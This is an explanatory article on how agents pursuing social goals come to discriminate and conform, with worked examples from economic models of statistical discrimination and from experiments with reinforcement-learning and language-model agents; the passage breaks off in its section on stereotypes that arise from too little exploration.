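# How agents that pursue social goals rationally come to discriminate and conform

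## What the claim says and what its terms mean

An agent with a social goal, such as finding a good partner or winning acceptance, can come to judge individuals by their group or to follow the crowd, even if it reasons well and dislikes nobody. Economists worked out versions of this idea for labour markets in the early 1970s. Computer scientists have since tested it in artificial agents, where an experimenter can control what each agent sees and stands to gain.

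Suppose an agent has to cross a river in a boat that needs two rowers. It gets a reward of 3 if its partner rows and 0 if the partner slacks. The agent cannot tell by looking who will row, but it can see that some candidates are purple and some are teal. On its past crossings, eight in ten purple partners rowed and two in ten teal partners did, so a purple partner is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average and a teal one 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The agent also saw the two boats ahead leave with purple partners, and the agents in them may have known something it doesn't. So it picks a purple partner and leaves the teal candidate behind, even though that candidate may be one of the two in ten who row.

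In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) built a version of this case as a computer game in which six players pair up to row across a river and collect apples. The players learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. The researchers gave them no view about purple or teal. When colour strongly predicted how a learner's training companions rowed, the learner came to choose partners by colour, and kept doing so among new companions whose colour predicted nothing.

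### The terms

A social goal is one whose achievement depends on the hidden traits, choices or judgements of other agents. Crossing with a partner is a social goal, but finding the shallowest place to wade across is not, because it depends only on the riverbed. Rational optimisation means choosing the action with the highest expected payoff given one's beliefs. An action's expected payoff is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. An agent can optimise rationally even if its beliefs are false or its choice turns out badly, as when it picks purple on the record above and draws a slacker.

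A group label is a visible mark of group membership, like the colour, that has no direct effect on payoffs. Discrimination is treating otherwise equal individuals differently because of their group label. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, uses nearly the same definition for economics, and warns that one must often specify in which respects the individuals are equal and whether their treatment must differ every time or only on average. The closest concept is plain differentiation, which Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, calls discrimination in the generic sense and regards as innocent. Turning down a teal candidate after watching them slack off is differentiation, while turning them down for being teal, without having watched them, is discrimination.

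Treating someone worse because of a trait is still discrimination when it benefits the person doing it. In *Discrimination*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sangiuliano describes a restaurateur who would lose racist customers by hiring staff of a certain race. Race then affects the restaurateur's profit, but refusing to hire someone because of it still seems discriminatory. Sangiuliano also sets out a generic definition of discrimination as disadvantage because of a trait. Under this definition, calling something discrimination does not imply that it is wrong, so explaining why it happens leaves open whether it is justified.

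When applied to artificial agents, "because of" can refer either to the discriminator's motives, which are hard to identify in a neural network, or to causes. The usual test for causes is to change the trait, hold everything else fixed and see whether the treatment changes. This test is hard to apply to people because it is often unclear which facts connected with someone's sex or race should stay fixed. The problem mostly disappears when an experimenter assigns the colours at random and can change a candidate's colour at will.

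A stereotype is a belief about individuals based on their group membership, and prejudice is a feeling about them on the same basis. Noba's *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*, a psychology teaching text, distinguishes both from discrimination using the example of Margaret, an 80-year-old who runs half-marathons. Assuming that she is frail is a stereotype, viewing her negatively because one views old people negatively is prejudice, and leaving her off a holiday invitation for fear that she will walk slowly is discrimination. The text counts only incorrect beliefs as stereotypes. A wider sense that includes accurate beliefs suits the rowing case better, because "purple partners usually row" is true of the group in the example but misleads about some of its members. In a classic definition quoted in EBSCO's *Prejudice and stereotyping*, the psychologist Gordon Allport described prejudice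 more narrowly, as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". The rowing agent has a stereotype and discriminates, but it feels no antipathy, and its generalisation is sound in the setting where it was learned.

Conformity is changing an answer or action towards what others say or do. Two people who both open umbrellas because they see rain are not conforming. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define compliance as giving in to a request, while the encyclopedia article *Compliance and Conformity* uses the word for outward conformity that aims at gaining a reward or escaping punishment. Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) makes a distinction that is more useful here, between two reasons for conforming. Under informational influence, people take what others say as evidence about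 reality. Under normative influence, people meet others' expectations and may voice a view they disbelieve.

Groupthink occurs when a group settles on a shared view without using the contrary evidence its members have. It differs from conformity, which is something an individual does. The University of Arkansas' *Groupthink* recounts that the psychologist Irving Janis gave the name to cohesive groups whose striving for unanimity overrides realistic appraisal. Agreement that a committee reaches after hearing every member's evidence is consensus rather than groupthink.

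### The contrast case: a taste for discrimination

Before the 1970s, the leading economic account of discrimination was Gary Becker's 1957 proposal that some people have "tastes for discrimination". In his encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic*, he measures the strength of such a taste by the income a person will forfeit to satisfy it. Suppose two workers are equally productive, but one asks for a wage of 50 and the other, who belongs to the group the employer prefers, asks for 60. An employer who hires the second gives up 10, so the taste is worth at least 10 to him.

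Becker's employer is also a rational optimiser, as Kevin Murphy stresses in Chicago Booth Review's *How Gary Becker saw the scourge of discrimination* (2015). In taste-based discrimination, the employer's payoff depends on the group itself, whereas in statistical discrimination the group matters only as evidence about a hidden trait. This suggests a way to tell them apart, since full and free knowledge of each individual would end statistical discrimination but not taste-based discrimination.

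The standard objection to Becker, which Onuchic credits to Kenneth Arrow, is that employers without a taste for discrimination would earn more and eventually take over the market. Black answers this in a later model by making job search slow. If some employers refuse to hire Black workers, or hire them only at lower wages, those workers expect less from continuing to search and accept lower offers, so unprejudiced employers profit by offering them less. Some employers' taste can therefore give others who do not share it an incentive to discriminate. This can make tastes and incentives hard to separate in a market, which is a reason to prefer experiments in which the experimenter sets the payoffs.

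### The argument in premises

Without any taste for or against a group, the claim runs as follows.

1. Social goals depend on facts about other agents that are hidden, like rowing skill, or not yet settled, like which of two agents will give way.
2. Finding out these facts costs time, attention or failed crossings, and an unsettled fact cannot be looked up at all.
3. Labels and other agents' behaviour are cheap to observe. They sometimes carry evidence about the hidden facts, and they are handy means of coordination.
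4. So the policy with the highest expected payoff may depend on labels and on what others do.
5. When agents follow such policies, the joint result may be unfair to individuals, or wrong about the facts.

The fourth line needs its "may" because the conclusion doesn't hold where colour predicts nothing and nobody else acts on it, or where checking the individual takes almost no time or effort. The fifth line needs separate support, since policies that depend on labels could in principle be harmless. Whether they do harm depends on how the label comes to matter, which can happen in four ways.

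The rowing agent used *inference from labels*. Colour and skill were correlated among its partners, so it guessed skill from colour. This is statistical discrimination, which Phelps and Arrow first modelled formally. An agent can use other agents' choices in the same way, copying them because those agents may know more.

An agent can also go wrong by *learning from its own limited experience*. Suppose purple and teal partners are equally good, and eight in ten of each will row. One newcomer in five will still meet a slacker on its first crossing with a teal partner. If it then chooses only purple partners, it will never learn that teal partners are just as good. Avoiding this takes exploration, which means giving up some expected benefit now to try an uncertain option and learn about it. Onuchic's survey describes employers in such learning traps. In one model it covers, by Bardhi, Guo and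 Strulovici, early differences in treatment correct themselves when employers learn from good news about workers, but keep growing when they learn from bad news, so that nearly equal workers end up with very different careers.

*Coordination with others* requires no hidden trait. Two agents who share a boat must settle who steers, and a habit such as "purple steers, teal rows" lets them do so at a glance. Once everyone expects the habit, it is an equilibrium, a set of behaviours in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. A teal agent who grabs the rudder only causes a collision. *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024) reports that reinforcement-learning agents quickly settled on similar group-based conventions. Human participants who took the agents' roles interpreted the groups' different behaviour as a sign of real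 differences between the groups.

Finally, agents may discriminate because of *reward or punishment by others*. Onuchic describes a model by Pęski and Szentes in which agents meet at random and may form profitable partnerships, and the groups differ only in their label. Each agent refuses partners from the other group because it expects its own group to shun it if it accepts them. In the rowing case, a purple agent might know that a teal candidate is a good rower and expect to earn 3 by crossing together. If the other purples would then refuse to row with it for seven further races worth 2.4 each, and it has no one else to row with, it would lose 16.8, so it declines, as does every agent in its position.

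Every agent in this last example acts in its own best interest, yet all of them forgo good crossings. Calling a behaviour optimal therefore means that it is best for an individual agent, given what the others do, and it can still be bad for the group. Onuchic makes the same point about Arrow's version of statistical discrimination, where discrimination is an inefficient result of failed coordination.

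### Three grades for judging a result

Results in this field are easy to overstate in either direction, so each needs to be graded as optimal for the agent, optimal only within its limits of memory, time or information, or an error. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give payoff formulas that show the difference. In the opening case, there are eight races, half of all candidates row, and eight in ten purple candidates row. The formulas then give these expected totals.

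| Policy | Expected total over eight races |
|---|---|
| Pick at random each time | 12.0 |
| Pick purple every time | 19.2 |
| Pick purple, keep a partner who rows, replace one who slacks | 23.25 |
| Pick purple once, watch every boat, then pick only known rowers | 23.4 |
| Know from the start who rows | 24.0 |

Picking purple in the first race is optimal because colour is the only information the agent has. An agent that cannot remember partners or follow the other boats does best to pick purple in all eight races, scoring 19.2. With a better memory, it would score higher and discriminate less. An agent that can remember partners and follow the other boats, but still picks by colour in the eighth race, makes a mistake that loses it about four points.

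The trained learners fell on both sides of this line. Some had a network with a memory component and some did not. The researchers scored how far each learner sorted partners by colour rather than by behaviour. Memory helped, as the average score over eight races fell from 6.8 to 4.6 for learners with memory and rose from 8.7 to 13.2 for those without. Even so, all the learners behaved more like the policy of always picking one colour than like the policy of keeping a good partner, although they had the information to do better. Their limits can explain this for the learners without memory, but for the others it looks like error, unless the training method itself counts as a limit. One can redescribe any mistake as the best that a sufficiently limited agent could do, so the middle grade means something only if one can identify the limit independently of the behaviour it is supposed to excuse.

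### Bias copied from training data

When the agents are language models, there is a rival explanation for their bias. They learn from human writing, which is full of stereotypes, and may simply repeat what they read. Such bias is inherited, while bias that arises from an agent's own interactions and incentives is newly formed. Models certainly can inherit bias. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) describes models that took on the biases of partisan American Twitter posts after further training on them.

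Guo and Xu (2025), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, tried to separate the two. They gave language-model agents numbers for names, assigned jobs at random and fixed every agent's chance of success at 80%. Within a single run, the agents came to link particular colleagues with particular jobs, with association scores of 0.8 to 1.0. These links vanished when averaged over all runs, as one would expect if each run formed its own. When the agents had ages, genders and descriptions of their looks instead of numbers, uneven links remained after averaging and followed familiar social stereotypes. The comparison is a good test of the direction of a bias. It is a weaker test of the mechanism, because if an agent happened to get the same job several times, its record would make it look suited to that job, and colleagues who said so may have been doing little more than remembering its past assignments.

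Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 18 models to separate the effect of a group label alone from that of ten rounds of shared history. When the agent lost something by giving points away, the label alone typically produced about 2 points of favouritism out of 10. History added roughly 3.5 to 8 points in most of the models, while a few of the newest split the points evenly throughout. Favouritism reversed in all fifteen OpenAI models in the study after scripted histories in which the agent's own group favoured the other side, which would not happen if the favouritism were a fixed in-group bias copied from human text.

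Language models might still conform because they copied a habit of imitation from human text. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that ChatGPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what other people had done even when those reports clearly revealed nothing about what the people preferred. An experimenter testing a language model can therefore rule out a copied preference for a particular group without ruling out a copied tendency to go along. The learners in the boat game are clearer evidence on this point because they learned from rewards in the game and had no human text to copy.

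## Judging individuals by their group

The rowing agent knew only a new candidate's colour. People choosing an employee or a tenant usually also have some evidence about the individual, such as a test score or a reference. They then have to decide how much weight to give the person's group relative to that evidence.

### Combining a group average with a score

The economist Edmund Phelps answered this in 1972 with a short piece of statistics. An employer wants to know a worker's skill but sees only a test score, which equals the skill plus a random error. The employer also knows the average skill in the worker's group, how widely skill varies within the group (the trait variance) and how large the test's errors tend to be (the noise variance). If skill and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the worker's skill is

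estimate = (1 − λ) × group mean + λ × score,

where λ = trait variance ÷ (trait variance + noise variance).

The number λ measures how reliable the test is. If the test is error-free, λ is 1 and a person's group doesn't affect the estimate. If the test is nearly worthless, λ is close to 0 and everyone in a group gets almost the same estimate.

Suppose skill has a mean of 100 and a variance of 100 among both purple and teal workers, but the test's noise variance is 25 for purple workers and 100 for teal workers, perhaps because its writers had purple candidates in mind. Then λ is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8 for purple workers and 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5 for teal workers.

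| Score | Estimate if purple | Estimate if teal |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 116 | 110 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 84 | 90 |

An employer rates a teal worker who scores 120 as 6 points less skilled than a purple worker with the same score, although the groups are equally skilled and the employer has made no mistake. The test is less reliable for teal workers, so a high score probably owes more to luck and the employer gives it less weight. The employer also gives less weight to a teal worker's low score, and so rates that worker above a purple worker with the same score.

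Economists often credit this noisy-test case to Phelps. But Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, point out that he mostly assumed the test was equally noisy for everyone, and that Black workers' skill had a lower mean and a larger variance. They found the assumption of a larger variance unappealing because it makes the test more reliable for Black workers, whereas research had found a college admissions test less reliable for them. A lower mean alone, unlike a noisier test, lowers a group's estimates by the same amount at every score. If the teal mean were 90 and the noise variance were 25 for both groups, a teal worker's estimated skill would be 2 points below that of a purple worker with the same score.

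Aigner and Cain also raised a more basic objection. In the noisy-test case, the average estimate is 100 in both groups. If employers pay what they think a worker is worth, both groups earn the same on average, and low-scoring teal workers gain what high-scoring ones lose. Aigner and Cain defined economic discrimination as unequal average pay for groups of equal average ability, so they concluded that the model does not describe it. Onuchic handles the disagreement by separating individual-level from group-level discrimination. The noisy test produces only individual-level discrimination, which is enough for the definition used here, because two people with the same score are treated differently based on their colour.

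A hiring cutoff is enough to produce a group-level gap as well. Suppose the employer hires only people whose estimated skill is at least 110. A purple candidate then needs a score of 112.5 and a teal candidate needs 120, so the employer hires about 13% of purple candidates and 8% of teal ones. Which group is hired at a higher rate depends on the cutoff. If the employer takes anyone with an estimate of at least 90, it hires about 87% of purple candidates and 92% of teal ones, so the unreliable test now helps teal candidates.

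Risk aversion can also lead employers to pay one group less on average. After the employer sees the score, the remaining variance in a worker's skill is the trait variance times (1 − λ), which is 20 for purple workers and 50 for teal ones. An employer who deducts a tenth of that variance from each wage will pay purple workers 98 on average and teal workers 95. Aigner and Cain worked out this version but doubted that it could explain real wage gaps, which they put at perhaps 10 to 30% between workers with equal schooling. Large firms can absorb a few bad hires, and the employers who mind risk least would bid up the wages of the underpaid group. A large wage penalty would also make it profitable for someone to develop a better test.

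Phelps's estimate has the smallest average squared error of any estimate based on the score and the group, so an employer who ignored the group would judge individuals less accurately. But it is optimal only for the evidence the employer has. If a teal worker takes the test four times and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, the noise variance of the average score falls from 100 to 25, and λ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A rational judge should therefore rely less on the group as evidence about the individual builds up. If a judge goes on relying on the group when more evidence is available, either using that evidence takes time, effort or money, or the judge is making a mistake.

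### Expectations that make themselves true

Phelps took the differences between groups as given, but Kenneth Arrow argued in 1973 that employers' beliefs can create them. If teal workers expect rejection, they have less reason to acquire skills, so fewer of them do, and the employers' low opinion becomes correct. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) builds this idea into a model of who gets the better jobs and includes a version simple enough to work through with arithmetic.

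In the simple version, everyone can do the basic job. Getting the better job is worth 0.7 to any worker, but only those who have trained can do it well. The cost of training is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across workers of each colour. An employer gains 2 by putting a trained worker in the better job and loses 3 by putting an untrained one there. The employer can't see who has trained and relies on a test. Trained workers pass 70% of the time, untrained workers fail 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. So employers give the better job to anyone who passes, refuse it to anyone who fails, and have to decide only about workers with unclear results.

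Suppose employers believe that 56% of purple workers have trained. Out of every 1,000 purple workers, 168 trained and 88 untrained workers would then have unclear results, so about 66% of those with unclear results would be trained. Employers break even at 60%, because 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3, so they accept these workers. A purple worker who trains is now certain to get the better job, and one who doesn't train gets it 20% of the time. Training raises the chance by 0.8, which is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The workers whose training costs are below 0.56 train, and they make up 56% of the group, as employers believed.

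Now suppose employers believe that 49% of teal workers have trained. By the same calculation, about 59% of those with unclear results are trained. This is just under the break-even point, so employers reject them. Training then raises a teal worker's chance of being hired from 0 to 0.7. That gain is worth 0.49, so 49% of teal workers train, which again matches what employers believed.

The two groups began identical but now differ, much more in jobs than in skill. About 65% of purple workers get the better job, compared with 34% of teal workers. Trained purple workers always get it, while three in ten trained teal workers do not.

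Nobody in this example gains from the low expectations. Employers earn about 0.86 per purple worker and 0.69 per teal worker, and purple workers would lose nothing if teal workers did better. (In a later model by Moro and Norman, which Onuchic describes, wages adjust across the two groups and the favoured group can profit.) But workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so one employer who treated teal workers more generously would not change anyone's decision. The low expectations therefore persist in equilibrium, although employers and teal workers would both do better if they all changed together.

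The employers are right that fewer teal workers have trained. They would be wrong to conclude that teal workers are less able, but as Coate and Loury note, the trap does not depend on that mistake. It can hold even if every employer understands exactly how it works. A firm that promotes from its own staff is in a better position because its workers do respond to its standards, so it could try a different promotion standard for a while and see whether more teal workers acquire the skills.

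### Whether preferential hiring breaks the trap

The simplest remedy would be to require employers to treat equal test results equally. Coate and Loury did not pursue this because, to enforce this rule, a regulator would have to see everything the employer sees, including impressions from interviews. They instead studied a quota that requires employers to put the same share of each group in the better job.

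In the example, employers then have to raise the share of teal workers in the better job from 34% to 65%. Accepting teal workers with unclear results raises it only to 59%. If teal workers are less than about 8.5% of the workforce, the cheapest way to close the rest of the gap is to accept some teal workers who fail, instead of turning away purple workers with unclear results. At first, employers need to accept about 14% of the teal workers who fail. But this gives untrained teal workers a better chance of getting the job, so training is worth less and fewer of them train. Employers must then accept more of those who fail. The process settles when 44% of teal workers train and employers accept 21% of the failures. Both groups now hold the better job at the same rate, but the gap in skill has grown from 7 percentage points to 12. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. If the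 government lifts the quota, employers go back to rejecting teal workers with unclear results.

Slightly different numbers give the opposite result. Suppose the better job is worth 0.6 to a worker, employers gain 5 from a trained worker and lose 6 from an untrained one, and teal workers are under 6% of the workforce. Before the quota, 48% of purple workers and 42% of teal workers train. Under the quota, the share of teal workers who train rises to 48%, and it stays there after the quota ends because employers now have good reason to accept unclear results from both groups.

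The two cases differ in how much a lower standard discourages training. In the first, more than half the workers train when employers are generous, and lowering the standard can discourage so many from training that no more of them get the better job. In the second, fewer than half train even when employers are generous, so a lower standard always puts more teal workers in the better job. Employers can then place equal shares of both groups in that job only by holding them to the same standard. As a rough rule, Coate and Loury say a quota will end the stereotype if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the strongest incentives. They think rewarding workers directly for advancing is more reliable, because it raises the return on training without lowering the standard.

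Laboratory experiments have so far produced better results for preferential hiring than the theory suggests. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, had people play the model's roles. The good outcome appeared easily but the patronising one did not. Participants invested more than the model predicts, which the researchers attributed to a certainty effect, an added preference for guaranteed outcomes. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, first induced statistical discrimination between firms and workers, then paid firms a subsidy for hiring from the disfavoured group. The subsidy practically eliminated the discrimination at every size and duration they tried. The patronising equilibrium is possible under the model's assumptions, but these experiments give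 no reason to expect it as the usual result.

### Whose application gets read

Employers in these models see test results without any effort. In practice, reading an application takes effort, and an employer may decide whether to read it after seeing the name at the top. *Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) extends Phelps's model by letting the decision maker choose how much effort to put into learning about each applicant.

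Suppose skill averages 100 among purple applicants and 95 among teal ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. An employer wants only people above 110 and gains one unit for each point of skill beyond that. Reading an application costs 0.5 units and reveals the applicant's skill exactly. About 16% of purple applicants are above 110, and reading a purple application brings in 0.83 units on average, before subtracting the cost. For teal applicants, the figures are about 7% and 0.29. The employer therefore reads every purple application and no teal ones. This small cost of reading reduces the share of teal applicants hired from 7% to zero, while the share of purple applicants hired stays at 16%.

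The same reasoning leads a landlord who accepts nearly everyone to the opposite pattern of attention. Suppose the landlord wants to avoid only tenants below 85 on the same scale. Reading now helps by catching bad tenants, which saves 0.83 per teal application and 0.29 per purple one. The landlord reads only the teal applications and rejects 16% of them, but accepts every purple applicant unread, including the 7% who are below 85. Bartoš and colleagues call this kind of market lemon-dropping and the earlier, more selective kind cherry-picking. The disfavoured group loses in both, because its applications get less attention when attention helps applicants and more when it hurts them.

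They tested this by answering real advertisements from employers in the Czech Republic and Germany and from landlords in the Czech Republic. The applicants were fictitious, with names that suggested either the ethnic majority or a minority. Each email linked to a CV or a personal website, so the researchers could record who opened it and how much they looked at. Employers put more effort into opening and reading the CVs of majority applicants, while landlords gathered more information about minority applicants. In Germany, some applicants also mentioned recent unemployment, which reduced employers' attention in much the same way as a minority name.

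The reversal between jobs and housing is the most informative part of the result, because a simple reluctance to deal with minority applicants would explain why employers skipped their CVs but not why landlords looked at them more closely. The reversal does not rule out taste-based discrimination, though, since an applicant's "quality" in the model is whatever the decision maker values, which could include a liking for one ethnic group. The experiments are good evidence that people allocate attention according to what they expect to gain from it, but weaker evidence about why they expect to gain less from attending to some groups.

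*Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) combines Arrow's self-fulfilling expectations with the assumption that attention takes effort. An employer has one promotion and two identical workers, Michael and Wendy, who decide how much effort to put into becoming productive. If the employer mostly watches Michael, Michael has a reason to make the effort and Wendy doesn't, which in turn makes it rational to watch Michael. This can happen only when watching workers is neither very easy nor very hard. Within part of that range, it is also the employer's most profitable equilibrium, because treating both workers alike would leave them poorly motivated and the employer poorly informed about them.

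Coate and Loury's employers would want to leave the discriminatory equilibrium if they could coordinate, but Echenique and Li's employer may prefer to stay in it. In Echenique and Li's model, making attention somewhat easier can also create discrimination where there was none, if attention was so hard at first that neither worker had much incentive. Their policy results also differ from the laboratory findings. A quota leaves only equilibria that treat the workers alike, while a subsidy for promoting the disfavoured worker never brings equality.

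### Accurate and inaccurate beliefs

Phelps's formula works only if the employer has the right numbers. A wrong belief about the group distorts the estimate more when the evidence about the individual is poor. If the teal mean is really 100 and the employer thinks it is 90, a teal worker who scores 120 on the reliable test gets an estimate of 114 instead of 116. With the same score on the unreliable test, the estimate is 105 instead of 110.

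Aigner and Cain thought such errors would not last, because employers who misjudge a group pay the wrong wages and lose out to competitors who judge it correctly. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, answer that many decisions bring little or no feedback, so an employer may never learn about the good workers it turned down. They trace some errors to mental shortcuts that exaggerate the differences between groups, and others to a lack of information. For instance, an employer might be right about a group's average ability but not know that its more able members tend to be the ones who apply.

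Bohren and colleagues ran an online experiment to show how easily beliefs about a group can be mistaken for dislike of it. First, 589 people took a 50-question maths quiz. Another 577 people, acting as employers, each saw 20 of the quiz-takers' profiles and stated the most they would pay to hire each person. They knew that their earnings depended on how many questions that person had answered correctly. The employers offered less to Americans than to Indians, and less to women than to men.

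A common way to find the cause is to compare the offers with actual performance. Americans and Indians did equally well on the quiz, so the lower offers to Americans would count as dislike of Americans. Women scored considerably lower than men, by more than the difference in offers, so by the same method the offers would count as dislike of men. But the employers, when asked, said they expected Indians to do much better than Americans and women to do only slightly worse than men. Given those beliefs, they were offering Indians less than they thought Indians were worth. What looked like favouritism towards Indians was a mixture of a false belief in their favour and some apparent distaste for them.

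When the researchers told the employers each group's actual scores, the offers came to reflect those scores more closely. Discrimination against Americans fell and discrimination against women rose. Correcting a false belief therefore reduces discrimination only when the belief exaggerated the difference between groups. Bohren and colleagues describe a similar pattern in John List's field study of sports card dealers, where the most experienced dealers had the most accurate beliefs about their customers and discriminated the most.

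The experiment also suggests a way to tell a sincere mistake from a belief that serves as an excuse. Someone who is misinformed should change their behaviour after getting credible information, while someone who uses a belief to excuse dislike probably won't. Researchers had rarely tested whether such beliefs were accurate. Of 105 empirical papers on discrimination in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018, Bohren and colleagues found that only 5% did so, although 47% tested whether the cause was taste or beliefs.

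The term "statistical discrimination" is a poor guide to how rational a decision was, because the same low wage offer could come from different kinds of belief. Acting on an accurate belief can be optimal for the employer. A belief based on too little information may be the best the employer could form. A belief that comes from a mental shortcut is an error unless the shortcut saves enough effort to justify the lost accuracy.

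### Boat races between learning agents

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, built a river-crossing game for learning agents. The game closely follows Phelps's problem, with colour as the group label and a candidate's rowing in earlier races as the evidence about the individual.

Their payoff formulas also apply when colour, unlike in the earlier case, doesn't predict who rows. If half of all candidates row, the chance ρ that the first partner rows is then 0.5 whichever colour the agent prefers. With the same rewards as before (R = 3 for a partner who rows, S = 0 for one who doesn't), the expected totals are as follows.

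| Policy | Two races | Eight races |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose one colour | 3 | 12 |
| Choose one colour, keep a partner who rows, replace one who doesn't | 3.75 | 21.0 |
| Choose by colour once, watch every boat, then choose only known rowers | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Know from the start who rows | 6 | 24 |

Half the time the first partner rows, and an agent that keeps this partner earns 6 over the two races. If the first partner doesn't row, the agent earns nothing in the first race. If it then picks a new partner by colour, it earns 1.5 on average in the second race, so its average total is 3.75. If it has watched the other boats and can pick a known rower, it earns 3 in the second race, so its average total is 4.5.

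Choosing by colour throughout again earns less than choosing by behaviour, so it is optimal only given an agent's limits. Under the formulas, an agent that watches every boat earns (number of races − 1) × (1 − ρ) × 3 more than one that always chooses by colour. This gain grows with the number of races and shrinks as colour becomes a better guide, reaching zero when colour predicts behaviour perfectly. In two races, the gain is 1.5 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.6 when ρ is 0.8.

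To test this with learning agents, the researchers first trained bots by rewarding each for one style of rowing. Some always paddled, which moves the boat quickly if both rowers do it. The others always flailed, which moves the boat slowly and loses points for a partner who paddles. A new learner then trained in a community of 20 bots, meeting five at a time. Every community had ten purple and ten teal bots, and ten paddlers and ten flailers. Only the link between colour and rowing style varied, in eleven steps. At one end of the range, all the purple bots paddled and all the teal bots flailed. In the middle, five bots of each colour paddled, and at the other end only the teal bots paddled.

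Each player also wore a badge, a pattern of four dark or white pixels that identified it for the length of a game. A learner could use the badge to recognise a good partner from an earlier race, though the colour was easier to see. Each game lasted two or eight races. The researchers trained 44 learners of each of four types, using two training algorithms, each with and without a memory component.

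After training, each learner played 50 games with unfamiliar bots whose colour had nothing to do with how they rowed. The researchers counted how often it shared a boat with purple paddlers, teal paddlers, purple flailers and teal flailers, and combined the counts into a discrimination index:

index = |purple paddlers − teal paddlers| + |purple flailers − teal flailers| − |purple paddlers − purple flailers| − |teal paddlers − teal flailers|.

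The first two terms measure sorting by colour and the last two measure sorting by behaviour. A learner that shared 25 boats with purple paddlers, 25 with purple flailers and none with teal bots would score 25 + 25 − 0 − 0 = 50. One that shared 25 with purple paddlers and 25 with teal paddlers would score −50. Games don't always offer the preferred kind of partner. In the researchers' simulations, an agent choosing purely by colour usually scored between 28 and 48, one choosing purely by behaviour scored between −48 and −28, and one choosing at random scored between −10 and 10.

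With the two-race games included, these were the learners' average scores across all the training communities.

| Memory | Races per game | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Learners discriminated less when they had trained on eight races, as expected if longer games make it more worthwhile to learn who rows well. Memory reduced discrimination in the shorter games too. Individual scores varied widely. In the last race, learners from communities where colour predicted nothing scored slightly below zero, while some from the most biased communities came close to the maximum for choosing by colour. The learners near the maximum were clearly able to get the partners they preferred, so their choices can't be explained by wanting good rowers but being unable to get into a boat with them.

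In the first race of a test game, a learner had not yet seen how its new companions rowed. Choosing by the colour that had worked in training was reasonable, and it did no harm on average because the colours were now equally good. By the last of eight races, learners with memory had evidence of how their companions rowed and no longer had this reason to go by colour, but they still did so to a degree that surprised the researchers.

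The formula for the gain from watching suggests a partial explanation. In a community where nearly all the purple bots paddle, a learner earns almost the full reward by following colour, so it gains little in training from learning the harder skill of tracking individuals. On this account, the agent lacks that skill when the researchers test it in a new community where colour is useless, and it loses a lot of reward by still following colour.

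In one respect, the learners discriminated less than the formulas predict. Their discrimination index rose roughly in line with the strength of the association between colour and paddling. In theory, it should jump as soon as colour becomes informative, because if purple bots are even slightly more likely to paddle, an agent with no other information does best by choosing purple every time. The researchers suggest that the learners were hedging, because five bots drawn from 20 may not reflect the whole community. Small reductions in the bias of a training community therefore made the learners less discriminatory, which would not happen if they always chose the likelier colour. The study had only one learner for each combination of colour, community, game length and type, so this overall trend is firmer evidence than any single learner's score.

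## Stereotypes from too little exploration

In Phelps's model, the employer already knows the average skill of each group. An agent that has to learn these averages from experience usually sees results only for the candidates it picks, just as police learn most about crime in the places they already patrol. The agent can therefore keep a false belief about any group it avoids.

### Settling on the first good group

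Suppose an agent chooses partners from four groups, and nine in ten members of every group are good partners. The agent doesn't know this. It starts by expecting a success rate of 0.5 from each group, and after each result it updates its estimate for the group it picked:

estimate = (1 + successes) ÷ (2 + successes + failures).

It always picks from the group with the highest estimate, and stays where it is if there is a tie.

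Say it tries purple first. One success raises its estimate for purple to 2/3 and a second raises it to 3/4, while the other groups stay at 1/2. The agent leaves purple only if its estimate for purple drops below 1/2, which happens when failures outnumber successes. Let x be the probability that this ever happens. With probability 0.1, the first partner fails and the agent leaves at once. With probability 0.9, the first partner succeeds, and the failures must then make up one step to draw level and another to get ahead. Each of those steps has probability x, so

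x = 0.1 + 0.9x².

The solutions are 1 and 1/9, and the smaller one applies when successes are more common than failures. The agent therefore leaves the first group with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, and the other 89% of the time it never tries another group. For any success rate p above one half, the probability of leaving is (1 − p)/p by the same argument.

| Success rate in every group | Chance of ever leaving the first group |
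|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.5 or lower | 100% |

So an agent is most likely to get stuck where good partners are common. If the success rate is one half or less, failures always outnumber successes eventually, and the agent moves on.

After 40 rounds with purple partners, a typical agent has seen 36 successes and estimates purple's success rate at 0.88. It still estimates 0.5 for the other groups. Its estimate for purple is about right, but its estimates for the others are far off, even though it has never had a bad experience with any of them.

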